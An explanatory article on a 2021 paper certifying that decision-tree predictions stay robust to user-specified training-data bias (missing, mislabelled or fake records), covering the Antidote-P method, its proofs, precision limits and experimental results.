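# Certifying Decision Trees Against Bias in Their Training Data: The 2021 Paper by Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni

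## The question the paper asks and its language for describing biased data

Banks, employers and courts use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, who gets a job and who is likely to reoffend. A learning algorithm takes a training set of past cases with known outcomes and produces a model that predicts the outcome of a new case. If the past cases are biased, the model can reproduce that bias. For example, a bank may have rejected some applicants because of discrimination, managers in some departments may have given women consistently lower performance scores, or a survey may have skipped low-income neighbourhoods. People who work with such data often have good reason to suspect a bias but can't tell which records it affected, so they don't know what to correct.

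In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021), Anna Meyer, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni ask whether suspected bias in the training data could have changed a particular prediction. This question can be answered without finding the bad records. A user specifies what kind of bias is plausible and how much of it, and the researchers' tool, Antidote-P, tries to prove that a given person would get the same prediction from every version of the training set that this description allows. Such a proof is called a certificate. They worked with decision trees because people can read a tree and see why it makes a prediction, which matters for sensitive decisions. All three were at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when they wrote the paper, which they presented at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference.

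### How a tree learns from nine applicants

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no tests, called predicates, such as "score ≤ 3". A decision stump is a tree of depth 1, which has a single test. Meyer and colleagues explain their method on stumps, using a simplified version of CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm from 1984. They handle deeper trees by repeating the procedure in each branch.

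Their running example is a hypothetical employer's record of nine applicants who took a test. Nobody scored 4.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicant | | yes | | | | | | yes | |
| Decision | reject | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept | accept | reject | accept |

To learn a stump, the algorithm has to find the predicate that best separates the acceptances from the rejections. Write T for the training set, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x describes a person and y is that person's label. The proportion of records with label i is

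prᵢ(T) = |{(x, i) ∈ T}| / |T|

where the vertical bars mean "number of records in". From these proportions the algorithm computes the Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are:

imp(T) = Σᵢ prᵢ(T) · (1 − prᵢ(T))

The impurity equals the chance that two records drawn at random, with replacement, have different labels. It is zero when all the labels agree, and with two labels it cannot exceed 0.5. A predicate φ divides T into a group L for which the answer is yes and a group R for which it is no, and the cost of the predicate is the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

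cost(T, φ) = |L| · imp(L) + |R| · imp(R)

The algorithm picks the predicate with the lowest cost and breaks ties arbitrarily.

For "score ≤ 3" the arithmetic is short. The four applicants in the low group all have rejections, so the impurity there is 0. Of the five in the high group, four have acceptances and one has a rejection, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The cost is therefore 4 × 0 + 5 × 0.32 = 1.6. No other predicate does as well on these nine records. A split on race, for comparison, costs about 3.43: the two Black applicants form a pure group of rejections, but the other seven divide three to four. ("Score ≤ 4" would also cost 1.6, but it produces the same two groups, so the tool treats it as the same predicate.)

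The stump gives a new applicant the most common label in the matching branch. An applicant with a score of 7 falls in the high group, where four of five were accepted, so the stump predicts "accept".

### From a suspicion to a set of datasets

One of those nine decisions looks odd because the applicant with a score of 8, who was Black, was rejected, while everyone else who scored above 3 was accepted. The employer may or may not have had a legitimate reason. Meyer and colleagues express this kind of doubt mathematically with a bias model, a function B that takes a training set T and returns a collection of training sets B(T), called the bias set. The bias set is meant to contain every dataset that might have existed had there been no bias. It always includes T itself, since T may be unbiased.

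Now let A be a learning algorithm that is deterministic, so that the same data always yield the same model, and write A(T′) for the model it learns from T′. The algorithm is pointwise robust on an input x if

there is a label i such that, for every T′ in B(T), A(T′)(x) = i.

"Pointwise" means that the property concerns a single input, so one applicant's prediction may be robust while another's, from the same tree and under the same bias model, is not. Because T belongs to its own bias set, the label i must be the one that the existing model already predicts.

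Checking the property by training a tree on every dataset in the bias set and comparing the predictions is infeasible for realistic data. Suppose a dataset includes 1,000 women, and up to 1% of them wrongly received a negative label. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of the 1,000 records, so a computer that trained a million trees a second would need over eight billion years to cover the bias set. This count assumes that any of the 1,000 labels could be corrected. If only 500 of the women had a negative label to begin with, the number is still roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰. Antidote-P instead uses abstract interpretation, which runs the learning algorithm once on a compact description of the whole bias set.

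Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) provide some evidence that a small change in the training data can alter a prediction. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, they searched for a slightly relabelled training set that would reverse a given prediction, rather than trying to prove that none existed. On a small dataset known as German, they could try every eligible change of a single label, retraining the network each time, and one changed label was enough to reverse 38 of the 182 predictions they examined. Those were neural networks, and the rate for decision trees could well differ. Finding a relabelled dataset that reverses the prediction proves that the prediction is not robust, but failing to find one proves nothing unless the search was exhaustive, whereas a certificate covers the whole bias set.

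### Missing records, wrong labels, fake records

Meyer and colleagues describe the bias set using three basic bias models, MISS, FLIP and FAKE. The names are easy to misread because each describes what went wrong with the data, while the function itself undoes the damage. To recover the unbiased dataset, MISS adds records that are missing from the data, and FAKE removes records that should not be there.

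MISS covers under-representation. Women may be scarce in a computer science department's admissions data for historical reasons, or a survey may have bypassed part of a city. With m as the largest number of records that could be missing,

MISSₘ(T) = {T′ : T′ ⊇ T and |T′ \ T| ≤ m}

which is every dataset that contains all of T and at most m further records. Nobody knows what the absent records would have looked like, so the definition allows them to be anything. For the nine applicants, MISS₁ returns the original dataset together with every dataset that has one extra applicant, of any race, with any score and either decision. If a score can be any real number, this is already an infinite set. The missing applicant might have scored 4.1, or 4.11, or 4.111, and each possibility counts as a separate dataset. No amount of computing power would make enumeration work here.

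With FLIP the people in the dataset are the right people, but some of the labels are wrong, as when a lender refused creditworthy applicants out of prejudice. With l as the largest number of wrong labels,

FLIPₗ(T) = {T′ : |T′| = |T|, |T \ T′| ≤ l, and T′ describes the same people as T}

On the hiring data, FLIP₁ returns ten datasets: the original and nine copies, each with a different applicant's decision flipped. FLIP₂ returns 46. The set is finite but grows very quickly with l.

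FAKE handles records that do not belong:

FAKEₖ(T) = {T′ : T′ ⊆ T and |T \ T′| ≤ k}

A malicious user may have entered fraudulent records, or whoever gathered the data may have innocently collected too many records about men, in which case some should be removed. For the nine applicants, FAKE₁ again gives ten datasets, the original and nine that each leave out one person.

### Aiming a bias model at a group

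The basic models are too broad for some suspicions. Someone who suspects that an employer treated Black applicants unfairly has no reason to doubt the rejection of a white applicant who scored 0. Each basic model therefore has a targeted version, in which only records that satisfy a condition g may change. This condition is a predicate on a person's features, the label, or both. If a personnel database seems to lack women, the user limits MISS to new records with gender = female.

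Meyer and colleagues suppose that at most one Black applicant in the hiring data was wrongly rejected. This is FLIP₁ with the condition "race is Black and the label is negative". Only the applicants with scores 1 and 8 meet the condition, so the bias set has three members, few enough to check by hand.

| Dataset | Accepted, scores 0–3 | Accepted, scores 5–9 | Cost of "score ≤ 3" | Prediction for a score of 7 |
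|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 1.6 | accept |
| Score 1 changed to "accept" | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3.1 | accept |
| Score 8 changed to "accept" | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 0 | accept |

"Score ≤ 3" remains the best predicate for splitting the data in all three cases. Each resulting tree predicts acceptance for a new Black applicant with a score of 7, so the prediction is pointwise robust under this bias model.

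Dropping the last four words would be a mistake. Suppose the user had chosen plain FLIP₁, which allows any one of the nine labels to be wrong, and the algorithm could split on race as well as on score. In one of the ten datasets, the applicant who scored 0 is labeled as accepted. The split "score ≤ 3" then has a weighted Gini impurity of 3.1, while a split on race has only about 2.86, because both Black applicants are labeled as rejected and five of the other seven as accepted. The algorithm would therefore split on race, and the resulting stump would reject every Black applicant, including the one with a score of 7. That applicant's prediction is robust under the narrower description of the bias but not under plain FLIP₁, which also allows errors in the labels of applicants who are not Black.

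### Combining biases, and why the order matters

Real datasets can have several faults at once. A user might think that up to some percentage of the women in a dataset wrongly received a negative evaluation, and also that some Black men's records are missing. Meyer and colleagues allow for this with composite models, which are lists of basic components, each with its own limit and condition. For instance, the list [MISS₂ with condition g, FAKE₁] gives every dataset that can be made by adding up to two records that satisfy g and then removing at most one record.

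The order in which the components are applied can change which datasets the bias set contains. In a small example in the paper's appendix, one component may add a single record, which must be a woman with label 1, and the other may flip the label of a single woman. If the addition comes first, the flip can change the new record's label to 0, so the bias set includes a dataset with one extra woman whose label is 0. If the flip comes first, that dataset can't be produced, because the new record is added after the flip. Adding first still allows every dataset that flipping first allows, since the flip can be applied to one of the original records instead.

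Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni prove that the order MISS, FLIP, FAKE gives the largest bias set, which contains every dataset obtainable under any of the other five orders. Their proof considers what can happen to a single record under each of those five. Additions come first so that the later steps can act on the new records. Flips come before removals because a removal may apply only to, say, negative labels, and a flip can give a record such a label, while a record that has already been removed cannot be flipped. The largest set is preferable because a certificate covers only the datasets in the bias set. If the set left out some possible histories merely because of the order, the guarantee would be weaker than the user had asked for.

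Several components of the same type can go in any order, except when a FLIP component has a condition on the label. In that case, an earlier flip can change a record's label and make the record ineligible for a later one. The paper gives this exception only in the appendix.

The language has no basic model for a wrong feature, such as a misreported test score. A composite of MISS and FAKE can imitate such an error by adding a corrected record and removing the original, but it also allows the added record to be unrelated to the removed one, so the bias set is far larger than the suspicion warrants. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) addresses this directly by defining the set of alternative datasets more freely. For example, a weight in the data may be off by up to 5 grams, or each woman's recorded salary may be too low by up to $10,000. But that paper's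 exact method applies to linear models with errors in their labels, not to trees.

### Individual fairness and data poisoning

Pointwise robustness is easy to confuse with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave that principle its standard form. They start from a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the purpose at hand, with a small value for people who are nearly alike. A classifier M assigns each person a probability for each outcome, and the requirement is

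D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. There is one classifier, and the comparison runs between people. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni keep the person fixed and let the training data vary.

Neither property implies the other. Across the three datasets in the table above, a score of 3 always leads to rejection and a score of 5 always leads to acceptance. Both predictions are robust, but anyone who considers 3 and 5 close scores will call the pair unfair. Conversely, a rule that ignores the test and gives everyone the majority outcome of the nine past applicants treats similar people alike, because it treats everyone alike. But it isn't robust, because the past decisions were five rejections and four acceptances, and changing one rejection to an acceptance would make the rule accept everyone instead of rejecting everyone.

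Both approaches depend on someone's judgement from outside the mathematics. Dwork and colleagues regard obtaining a suitable measure of similarity as one of the hardest parts of their framework, and for a bias model someone must similarly decide which datasets are plausible alternatives. In the closest earlier work on fairness, Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson also studied how one person's prediction changes between models trained on similar datasets, but they defined similar datasets as ones that differ by the removal of a single record.

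Most of the technical groundwork came from research on data poisoning. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a training set to influence the model, and a certificate against poisoning is a proof that tampering up to some limit cannot change a prediction. This is formally very close to pointwise robustness, because a proof that covers every dataset in a set holds whether the data was altered deliberately or carelessly. The bias language can express the usual attacks, with FAKE describing an attacker who inserts records and FLIP describing one who corrupts labels. Antidote, the 2020 tool that Antidote-P extends, dealt only with inserted records.

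Most poisoning certificates are built around one fixed kind of change. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact certificate for neural networks, which are much harder to certify than trees, but only against flipped labels. Many earlier methods also altered the learner to get their guarantees, for instance by adding randomness or combining the votes of many models, which makes the result harder for a person to understand. Meyer and colleagues left the tree-learning algorithm as it was and let the user define the kind of change. To their knowledge, no other work on poisoning had let users limit the change to a particular group of people.

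## How the tool proves that a prediction cannot change

Antidote-P uses abstract interpretation to cover a whole bias set in one run of the learning algorithm, computing a range for every number the algorithm calculates. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the technique in 1977 to establish facts about a computer program without trying every possible input. Here the program is the learning algorithm, and its input is the training set. In a 2023 conference keynote, *What Can Program Analysis Say About Data Bias?*, Albarghouthi presented the work on biased data as an adaptation of ideas from program analysis.

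The technique computes a range that always contains the true answer but may also contain values the program can't produce. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 1, and the number is known only to lie between 2 and 5. Doubling turns the range [2, 5] into [4, 10], and adding 1 turns that into [5, 11]. These two steps cover infinitely many inputs and show that the result can't exceed 11. If the program instead subtracts the number from itself, the answer is always 0, but arithmetic on ranges gives [2, 5] − [2, 5] = [−3, 3], because nothing in the two ranges shows that both numbers are the same.

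### What Antidote could already do

Samuel Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni applied abstract interpretation to the training of decision trees in a tool called Antidote. They described it in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019), which appeared at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2020. Other researchers had used the technique to check finished neural networks, with a description that covers many versions of one input, such as slightly altered copies of an image. Antidote's description covers many versions of the training set, and its analysis follows the learning process itself.

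The tool uses a pair ⟨T, n⟩ to represent the dataset T together with every dataset made by removing up to n of its records, which are the ones an attacker may have inserted. In a shorter version of *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* for *Communications of the ACM*, the three researchers illustrate the idea with 13 points on a line, each white or black. Removing up to two points gives 92 possible training sets. A tree learner does not need to see each set in full, because it chooses splits and labels by counting, and it is easy to work out how much a count can change when up to two points are removed.

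A proof about one input does not require the whole tree, because an input takes a single path from the top of the tree to a label. Antidote therefore uses a version of the learner that builds only this path. The learner chooses a split, keeps only the records on the input's side, and repeats. This avoids the hard problem of describing a whole collection of trees. For one image of a handwritten digit, with a training set of 13,007 ones and sevens, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that the label would always be "seven" even if an attacker had contributed up to 192 of the training images. That bias set contains about 10⁴³² datasets.

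Meyer and colleagues kept Antidote's overall procedure but replaced the number n, which allows only for removals, with a bias model. They therefore had to work out how much the counts can change when records may be missing or mislabelled, when only some groups are affected, and when several biases occur together. They also had to change how the tool updates the description when a split divides the data.

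### Bounding the share of each label

The calculation starts from the proportion of records with each label. Let cᵢ be the number of records in T with label i. Under MISSₘ the unbiased dataset may contain up to m further records. The share of label i is lowest when all m of them have some other label, and highest when all m have label i. This gives the interval

[ cᵢ / (|T| + m), (cᵢ + m) / (|T| + m) ]

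The share of label i is highest when all the added records have label i and lowest when none do. If the added records include a with label i and b with other labels, the share is (cᵢ + a) / (|T| + a + b), which rises as a grows and falls as b grows.

Under FLIPₗ the size of the dataset stays the same. The share is lowest when l records lose label i and highest when l records gain it, except that no more records can lose the label than have it, and no more can gain it than lack it:

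[ (cᵢ − min(l, cᵢ)) / |T|, (cᵢ + min(l, |T| − cᵢ)) / |T| ]

The employer in the hiring example accepted four of the nine applicants. If one record may be missing, the accepted share lies in [4/10, 5/10], and if one label may be wrong, it lies in [3/9, 5/9]. The paper's examples give [4/10, 6/10] and [4/9, 6/9], which do not follow from its formulas for four acceptances. The bias set for MISS is infinite, but the missing applicant's score does not affect the count.

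For FAKE, Meyer and colleagues improved on Antidote's published formula. In the 13-point example, one side of the split holds seven white points and two black ones. If up to two points may be removed, Antidote's formula puts the share of white points in [5/9, 1]. The lower bound divides the smallest possible number of white points, five, by the largest possible group size, nine. But removing two white points also shrinks the group to seven, so the true minimum is 5/7. The 2021 formula reduces both counts together and gives 5/7.

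Targeting a bias model can narrow these intervals. If the missing records must be women's but could have either label, the MISS interval is unchanged, because the worst case is still m records with the same label. If they must be records of women the employer accepted, the accepted share can only go up, so the interval's lower end becomes the present share, cᵢ / |T|. For FLIP, the number of records that meet the condition also limits how many labels can change.

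### From shares to a verdict

Next, for each predicate φ that the learner could split on, the tool must describe the two groups that φ would create. For FLIP and FAKE, it can divide T in the usual way and apply the same bias model to each part. This works because these models only alter or remove records already in T, and flipping a label never moves a person to the other group, since a predicate tests features and ignores the label.

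Suppose the split φ is "score ≤ 3" and the bias model uses MISS with the condition g, "gender = female", to allow for missing women. Only women with a score of 3 or less can be missing from the low group. If the condition stayed the same after the split, the description of that group would include datasets in which a woman with a score of 8 is among the low scorers. The tool therefore narrows the condition from g to "g and φ". The limit m stays the same in both groups, since all the missing records might belong to either one.

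From here the tool repeats the learner's arithmetic with intervals in place of numbers. The impurity of a group becomes

impᵃ = Σᵢ prᵢᵃ × ([1, 1] − prᵢᵃ)

where the superscript a marks the interval version of a quantity. The cost of a predicate is again the impurity of each group times its size, added together. The size may itself be an interval: a group of s records can have anywhere from s to s + m records under MISS, and from s − k to s under FAKE, but always exactly s under FLIP.

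An ordinary learner would now pick the predicate with the lowest cost. Because the costs here are intervals, there may be no clear lowest one, so the tool finds the smallest upper end among them, called the least upper bound. It keeps every predicate whose cost could be at or below this bound, since any of these might be the best split for some dataset in the bias set, and can safely discard the rest.

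For each predicate it keeps, the tool compares the intervals for the labels' shares in the new person's group. If one label's lowest share is above every other label's highest share, that label is the only possible outcome of the split. If the intervals overlap or touch, the tool records each label that might win. It then pools the labels from all the predicates and certifies the prediction if there is only one. If there are more, the result is inconclusive, not proof that the prediction would change, because the extra label may come from a combination of values that no actual dataset has.

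### The Black applicant with a score of 7

Meyer and colleagues apply this procedure assuming that the employer wrongly rejected at most one Black applicant. When the tree splits on "score ≤ 3", the high group has either four or five acceptances out of five, depending on whether the rejection at score 8 was wrong. The accepted share is [0.8, 1] and the rejected share is [0, 0.2]. These ranges do not overlap, so a new Black applicant with a score of 7 gets "accept" in every case, and the tool certifies the prediction.

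This example assumes that "score ≤ 3" is the only split the tool keeps. The tool might keep others if the learner can choose any threshold. The paper does not work through that case, but its formulas apply directly to the nine applicants.

Under "score ≤ 3", the impurity of the high group is [0.8, 1] × [0, 0.2] + [0, 0.2] × [0.8, 1] = [0, 0.4]. In the low group, one of the four rejections may be wrong, so the accepted share is [0, 0.25] and the impurity is [0, 0.5]. The total impurity, weighted by group size, is 4 × [0, 0.5] + 5 × [0, 0.4] = [0, 4].

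Under "score ≤ 7", the low group has seven records, three or four of them acceptances, so each label has a share of [3/7, 4/7] and the impurity is [18/49, 32/49]. The high group has two records, with an accepted share of [1/2, 1] and an impurity of [0, 1]. The total impurity, weighted by group size, is 7 × [18/49, 32/49] + 2 × [0, 1], or about [2.57, 6.57]. Since 2.57 is below 4, the tool has to keep this split as well. Under this split, a person with a score of 7 falls in the low group, where either label could have the majority.

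The table gives the same calculation for every threshold, next to the costs computed directly from the three datasets in the bias set.

| Split | Cost by interval arithmetic | Actual cost in the three datasets | Accepted share in the group with score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| score ≤ 0 | [3, 5] | 3.75 to 4 | [4/8, 5/8] |
| score ≤ 1 | [2.29, 6.29] | 2.86 to 4.43 | [4/7, 5/7] |
| score ≤ 2 | [1.33, 5.33] | 1.67 to 4 | [4/6, 5/6] |
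| score ≤ 3 | [0, 4] | 0 to 3.1 | [4/5, 1] |
| score ≤ 5 | [1.2, 5.2] | 1.6 to 3.9 | [3/4, 1] |
| score ≤ 6 | [2, 6] | 2.67 to 4.33 | [2/3, 1] |
| score ≤ 7 | [2.57, 6.57] | 3.43 to 4.43 | [3/7, 4/7] |
| score ≤ 8 | [3, 5] | 3.75 to 4 | [3/8, 4/8] |

The smallest upper bound among the thresholds is 4, and no threshold has a lower bound above 4, so the tool discards none of them. Five thresholds lead only to acceptance. The tool gives no verdict because "score ≤ 7" leaves the label undetermined, as do "score ≤ 0" and "score ≤ 8", which allow a tie.

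Yet the prediction is robust, since retraining on each of the three datasets leads to acceptance. The proof fails because the cost intervals are too wide. The actual cost of "Score ≤ 3" is never above 3.1, while the costs of the three thresholds that leave the label undecided are never below 3.43. With exact costs, the tool would discard all three thresholds and certify the prediction.

The excess arises when the tool computes impurity. To get the upper end of [0.8, 1] × [0, 0.2], it multiplies an accepted share of 1 by a rejected share of 0.2, although the two shares must add up to 1. The subtraction example had the same fault. That group's true impurity never exceeds 0.32, but the interval extends to 0.4. An implementation that computed the range of p(1 − p) directly, with p as the accepted share, would certify this applicant.

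### Why a certificate can be trusted

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that is not robust. Meyer and colleagues prove soundness one step at a time. For any dataset T′ in the bias set, the true share of each label lies inside the computed interval, both for the whole dataset and for each group after a split, because the formulas above were derived from the worst cases. Interval arithmetic preserves this property, since if two numbers lie in two intervals, their sum and product lie in the sum and product of those intervals. The true impurities and costs for T′ therefore lie inside their intervals too.

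Let φ′ be the predicate that the learner would pick for T′, and let φ* be the predicate that sets the least upper bound. On T′, the cost of φ′ is at most the cost of φ*, because the learner picks the predicate with the lowest cost, and the cost of φ* is at most the least upper bound. So the lower end of the interval for φ′ can't be above that bound, and the tool must have kept φ′. The labels the tool collected therefore include the one that the learner would assign after splitting on φ′. If the tool collected only one label, the tree learned from T′ predicts that label. The same reasoning applies to every T′ in the bias set, even when there are ties, because the tool keeps every predicate and label that could win one.

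This argument guarantees that the tool finds every label that could occur, but the tool may also find labels that could not, as happened with the applicant above. The method is therefore incomplete, meaning that it cannot certify some robust predictions.

### Where the method loses precision

For a single MISS, FLIP or FAKE component, Meyer and colleagues show that the bounds on the label shares are as tight as possible, because some dataset in the bias set reaches each end of the interval. The imprecision comes from how the tool uses the intervals afterwards.

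Composite bias models are an exception, since their bounds are loose from the start. The appendix gives an example with seven records, two labelled 0 and five labelled 1. Suppose two records may be missing and two labels may be wrong, but only one of the records labelled 0 meets the condition for flipping. The lowest possible share of label 0 is then 1/9, reached by adding two records labelled 1 and flipping the one eligible 0. The formula gives a minimum of 0 because it includes the added records among those that could flip from 0 to 1, even though it also counts them as labelled 1 when they are added.

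The tool also loses precision in deeper trees, because it assumes the worst case in every branch. Suppose that a training set has 10,000 records and that up to ten of them (0.1%) have wrong labels. If the top split sends 5,000 records each way, all ten errors could be on the left or all ten on the right, so the tool allows for ten in each group, or 0.2%. After another even split, it allows for ten errors among 2,500 records, or 0.4%. The groups cannot all contain ten errors when the whole dataset has at most ten, but the tool does not track how many errors it has already assumed in other branches.

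When several splits survive in a deeper tree, each one gives a different group of records to carry down to the next level. Antidote's basic version merged these groups into one description, which could be very imprecise. Drews and colleagues give an example with nine points, at the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, of which at most one is suspect. The input to classify is 4, and the surviving splits are "x ≤ 3" and "x ≤ 4". The first split keeps the input with the points 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the second keeps it with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Either way, five points remain, with at most one suspect among them. But a single pair ⟨T, n⟩ that covers both possibilities has to include all nine points and allow for the removal of up to five.

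Drews and colleagues call the remedy a disjunctive domain. The tool keeps the two groups as separate descriptions, each with five points and at most one suspect, and continues the analysis on each. Because it doesn't merge them, it can prove more predictions robust. But each description may produce several more at the next level, so their number can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. If ten splits remain at each level, a tree of depth 3 can require 1,000 descriptions. Meyer and colleagues accepted the extra memory use and chose the disjunctive domain for Antidote-P. They also suggested replacing the intervals with a richer kind of description, which could tighten the bounds.

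## How many predictions were certified and how many were left undecided

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on four public datasets. Adult Income has 32,561 training records from a census, and the tree predicts whether a person has a high income. COMPAS has 4,629 records of criminal defendants, and the tree predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Drug Consumption has 1,262 records that link personality scores to drug use. MNIST 1/7 consists of the 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens that Drews and colleagues had used for Antidote. Meyer and colleagues rounded every pixel in these images to black or white to save time and memory.

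For each dataset, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni chose the smallest tree depth at which another level would improve accuracy by no more than 1%. This gave depth 2 for Adult Income (83% accuracy) and MNIST 1/7 (97%), and depth 1 for COMPAS (64%) and Drug Consumption (76%). They then counted the test inputs whose predictions the tool could certify if a given share of the training set, from 0.05% to 1%, might be biased. They knew of no other tool to compare it with.

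The table gives the certification rates under FLIP, in percent. Dashes mark runs that failed because they needed more than 96 GB of memory.

| Dataset | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 70 | 63 | 38 |
| Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| Adult Income | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |
| COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

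A limit of 0.2% allows 65 wrong labels in Adult Income, nine in COMPAS and two or three in Drug Consumption. The certification rate for Drug Consumption barely changes at first, then falls from 85.1% to 7.1% as the limit rises from 0.7% to 1%, a difference of about four labels. Sudden drops like this are natural in a stump, because certification depends only on which side of each surviving split a person falls on. Many people therefore lose their certificates together when one more split survives or one more majority comes into doubt.

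### Why the datasets differ

Meyer and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because some datasets are easier to split than others. The best first split has a normalised impurity of 0.30 on Adult Income, 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.45 on COMPAS, compared with about 0.18 for "score ≤ 3" on the nine job applicants. The maximum is 0.5, so the best first split on COMPAS does little to separate the defendants who reoffended from those who did not. When separation is this poor, other splits are likely to be almost as good as the best one, and a few changed records can make one of them the best. The majority in each branch also tends to be small, so a few changed records can overturn it.

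This is a conjecture, and the costs alone don't predict the order of the datasets' certification rates. Adult Income has the lowest cost, yet its rates are mostly below those of Drug Consumption. But the trees differ in depth, and deeper trees are harder to certify. When all three trees have depth 2, the rates under FLIP at 0.2% are 70.2% for Adult Income, 55.9% for Drug Consumption and 27.7% for COMPAS, the order the costs would predict. Still, these are only three datasets, and a low cost can also come from lopsided labels rather than good separation. If nine records in ten have the same label, for example, the impurity is only 0.18 before any split.

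### Wrong labels do more damage than missing records

The next table compares four bias models at 0.2% bias. For the composite models, the 0.2% is a total, so "MISS + FAKE" allows 0.1% of each.

| Dataset | MISS | FLIP | MISS + FAKE | MISS + FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| MNIST 1/7 | 93 | 88 | 93 | 91 |
| Adult Income | 72.8 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 71.1 |
| COMPAS | 52.9 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 50.5 |

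FLIP has the lowest certification rate on every dataset except Drug Consumption, where the looser bounds for composite models may explain the exception. A flipped label changes the margin between two classes by two, since it takes a record from one side and adds it to the other. If a branch has 60 acceptances and 40 rejections, one flip can cut the lead from 20 to 18, while one missing record can only cut it to 19.

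A user could also describe a wrong label as one fake record plus one missing record. Covering wrong labels in 0.1% of COMPAS this way requires 0.1% FAKE and 0.1% MISS, which gives a certification rate of 52.9%, compared with 71.5% for FLIP at 0.1%. (The paper's text gives 50.5% instead of 52.9%, but its table lists 50.5% for MISS + FLIP.) A user who trusts everything in the records except the labels can therefore certify more predictions by using FLIP.

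The certification rate also rises when the bias is limited to one group, because the bias set is smaller. If only Black defendants with a positive label can be mislabeled, the rate for COMPAS under FLIP at 0.2% rises from 47.8% to 71.5%. For Adult Income, limiting the errors to women with a negative label raises the rate from 70.2% to 74.4%. The highest rate on the three datasets about people is 98.8%, for Adult Income when up to 0.05% of the records are missing and all the missing records describe women with a negative label. Without the restriction to that group, the rate is 96.0%.

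However, the size of the bias set is a poor guide to how hard certification is. With up to 1% of records missing from MNIST 1/7, there are more than 10³⁰⁴⁶⁰ possible datasets, and the tool still certified 68% of the test images.

### Time, memory and depth

On most datasets a certificate took less than a tenth of a second, but Adult Income took far longer. Under FLIP, a single test input from that dataset took 0.6 seconds at 0.1% bias, 74 seconds at 0.2% and 810 seconds at 0.4%. At 0.6% it took 5,200 seconds and 60 GB of memory, so one processor would need two months to check 1,000 people.

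The main reason is the number of possible splits. The features in Adult Income have 22,100 distinct values, compared with 219 in Drug Consumption and 53 in COMPAS, and the tool has to consider a predicate for each one. As the bias grows, more of these predicates remain possible, and in a tree of depth 2 the tool must keep a separate description for each of them. The hardest cases therefore take the longest and have the fewest certified predictions. On Adult Income at 0.4% bias, an input took 77 seconds under MISS, where the tool certified 60.9% of predictions, and 810 seconds under FLIP, where it certified 34.8%.

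Deeper trees also have lower certification rates, because the tool assumes the worst case in every branch. For COMPAS under FLIP at 0.1%, the rate is 71.5% at depth 1, 51.5% at depth 2 and 34.0% at depth 3. For Drug Consumption, it falls from 94.5% to 83.8% and then to 8.5%.

### The predictions left undecided

A prediction without a certificate may still be robust. To find out how many could change, Meyer and colleagues picked 100 COMPAS test inputs at random and tried 10,000 random relabellings of the training data at each level of bias, learning a new tree each time. At least one relabelling changed the prediction for 4 of the 100 inputs at 0.5% bias, 15 at 1%, 27 at 2% and 32 at 3%.

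Most predictions remained undecided. At 0.5%, the tool certified 9.3% of predictions, and 86.7% were neither proved nor refuted. The second figure is approximate because the certification rate covers the whole test set, while the counterexamples come from only 100 inputs. At 3%, the undecided share was 68.0%.

Random relabelling is a weak test. At 0.5%, up to 23 labels in COMPAS may be wrong, and the experiment tried 10,000 of the roughly 7 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 23 labels. Random flips also tend to cancel each other because they fall on both labels and on both sides of a split, whereas a damaging set of flips pushes in one direction. The true share of predictions that could change at 0.5% might therefore be anywhere from about 4% to about 90%. Meyer and colleagues recommended tighter bounds, which would certify more of the robust predictions, and a smarter search for counterexamples.

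### An exact answer for linear regression

A year later the same three researchers closed the gap completely for a different kind of model. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, consider a model that predicts a number, such as a salary, as a weighted sum of a person's features. Let X be the table of features in the training data and y the list of labels. Least-squares regression has a formula for the weights:

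θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The prediction for a new person x is xᵀθ, which can be rewritten as

z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The numbers in z depend on the features but not on the labels. If label yᵢ changes by some amount δ, the prediction changes by exactly zᵢδ, whatever happens to the other labels. The worst case for k wrong labels is therefore the sum of the k largest changes that individual labels could cause in the prediction.

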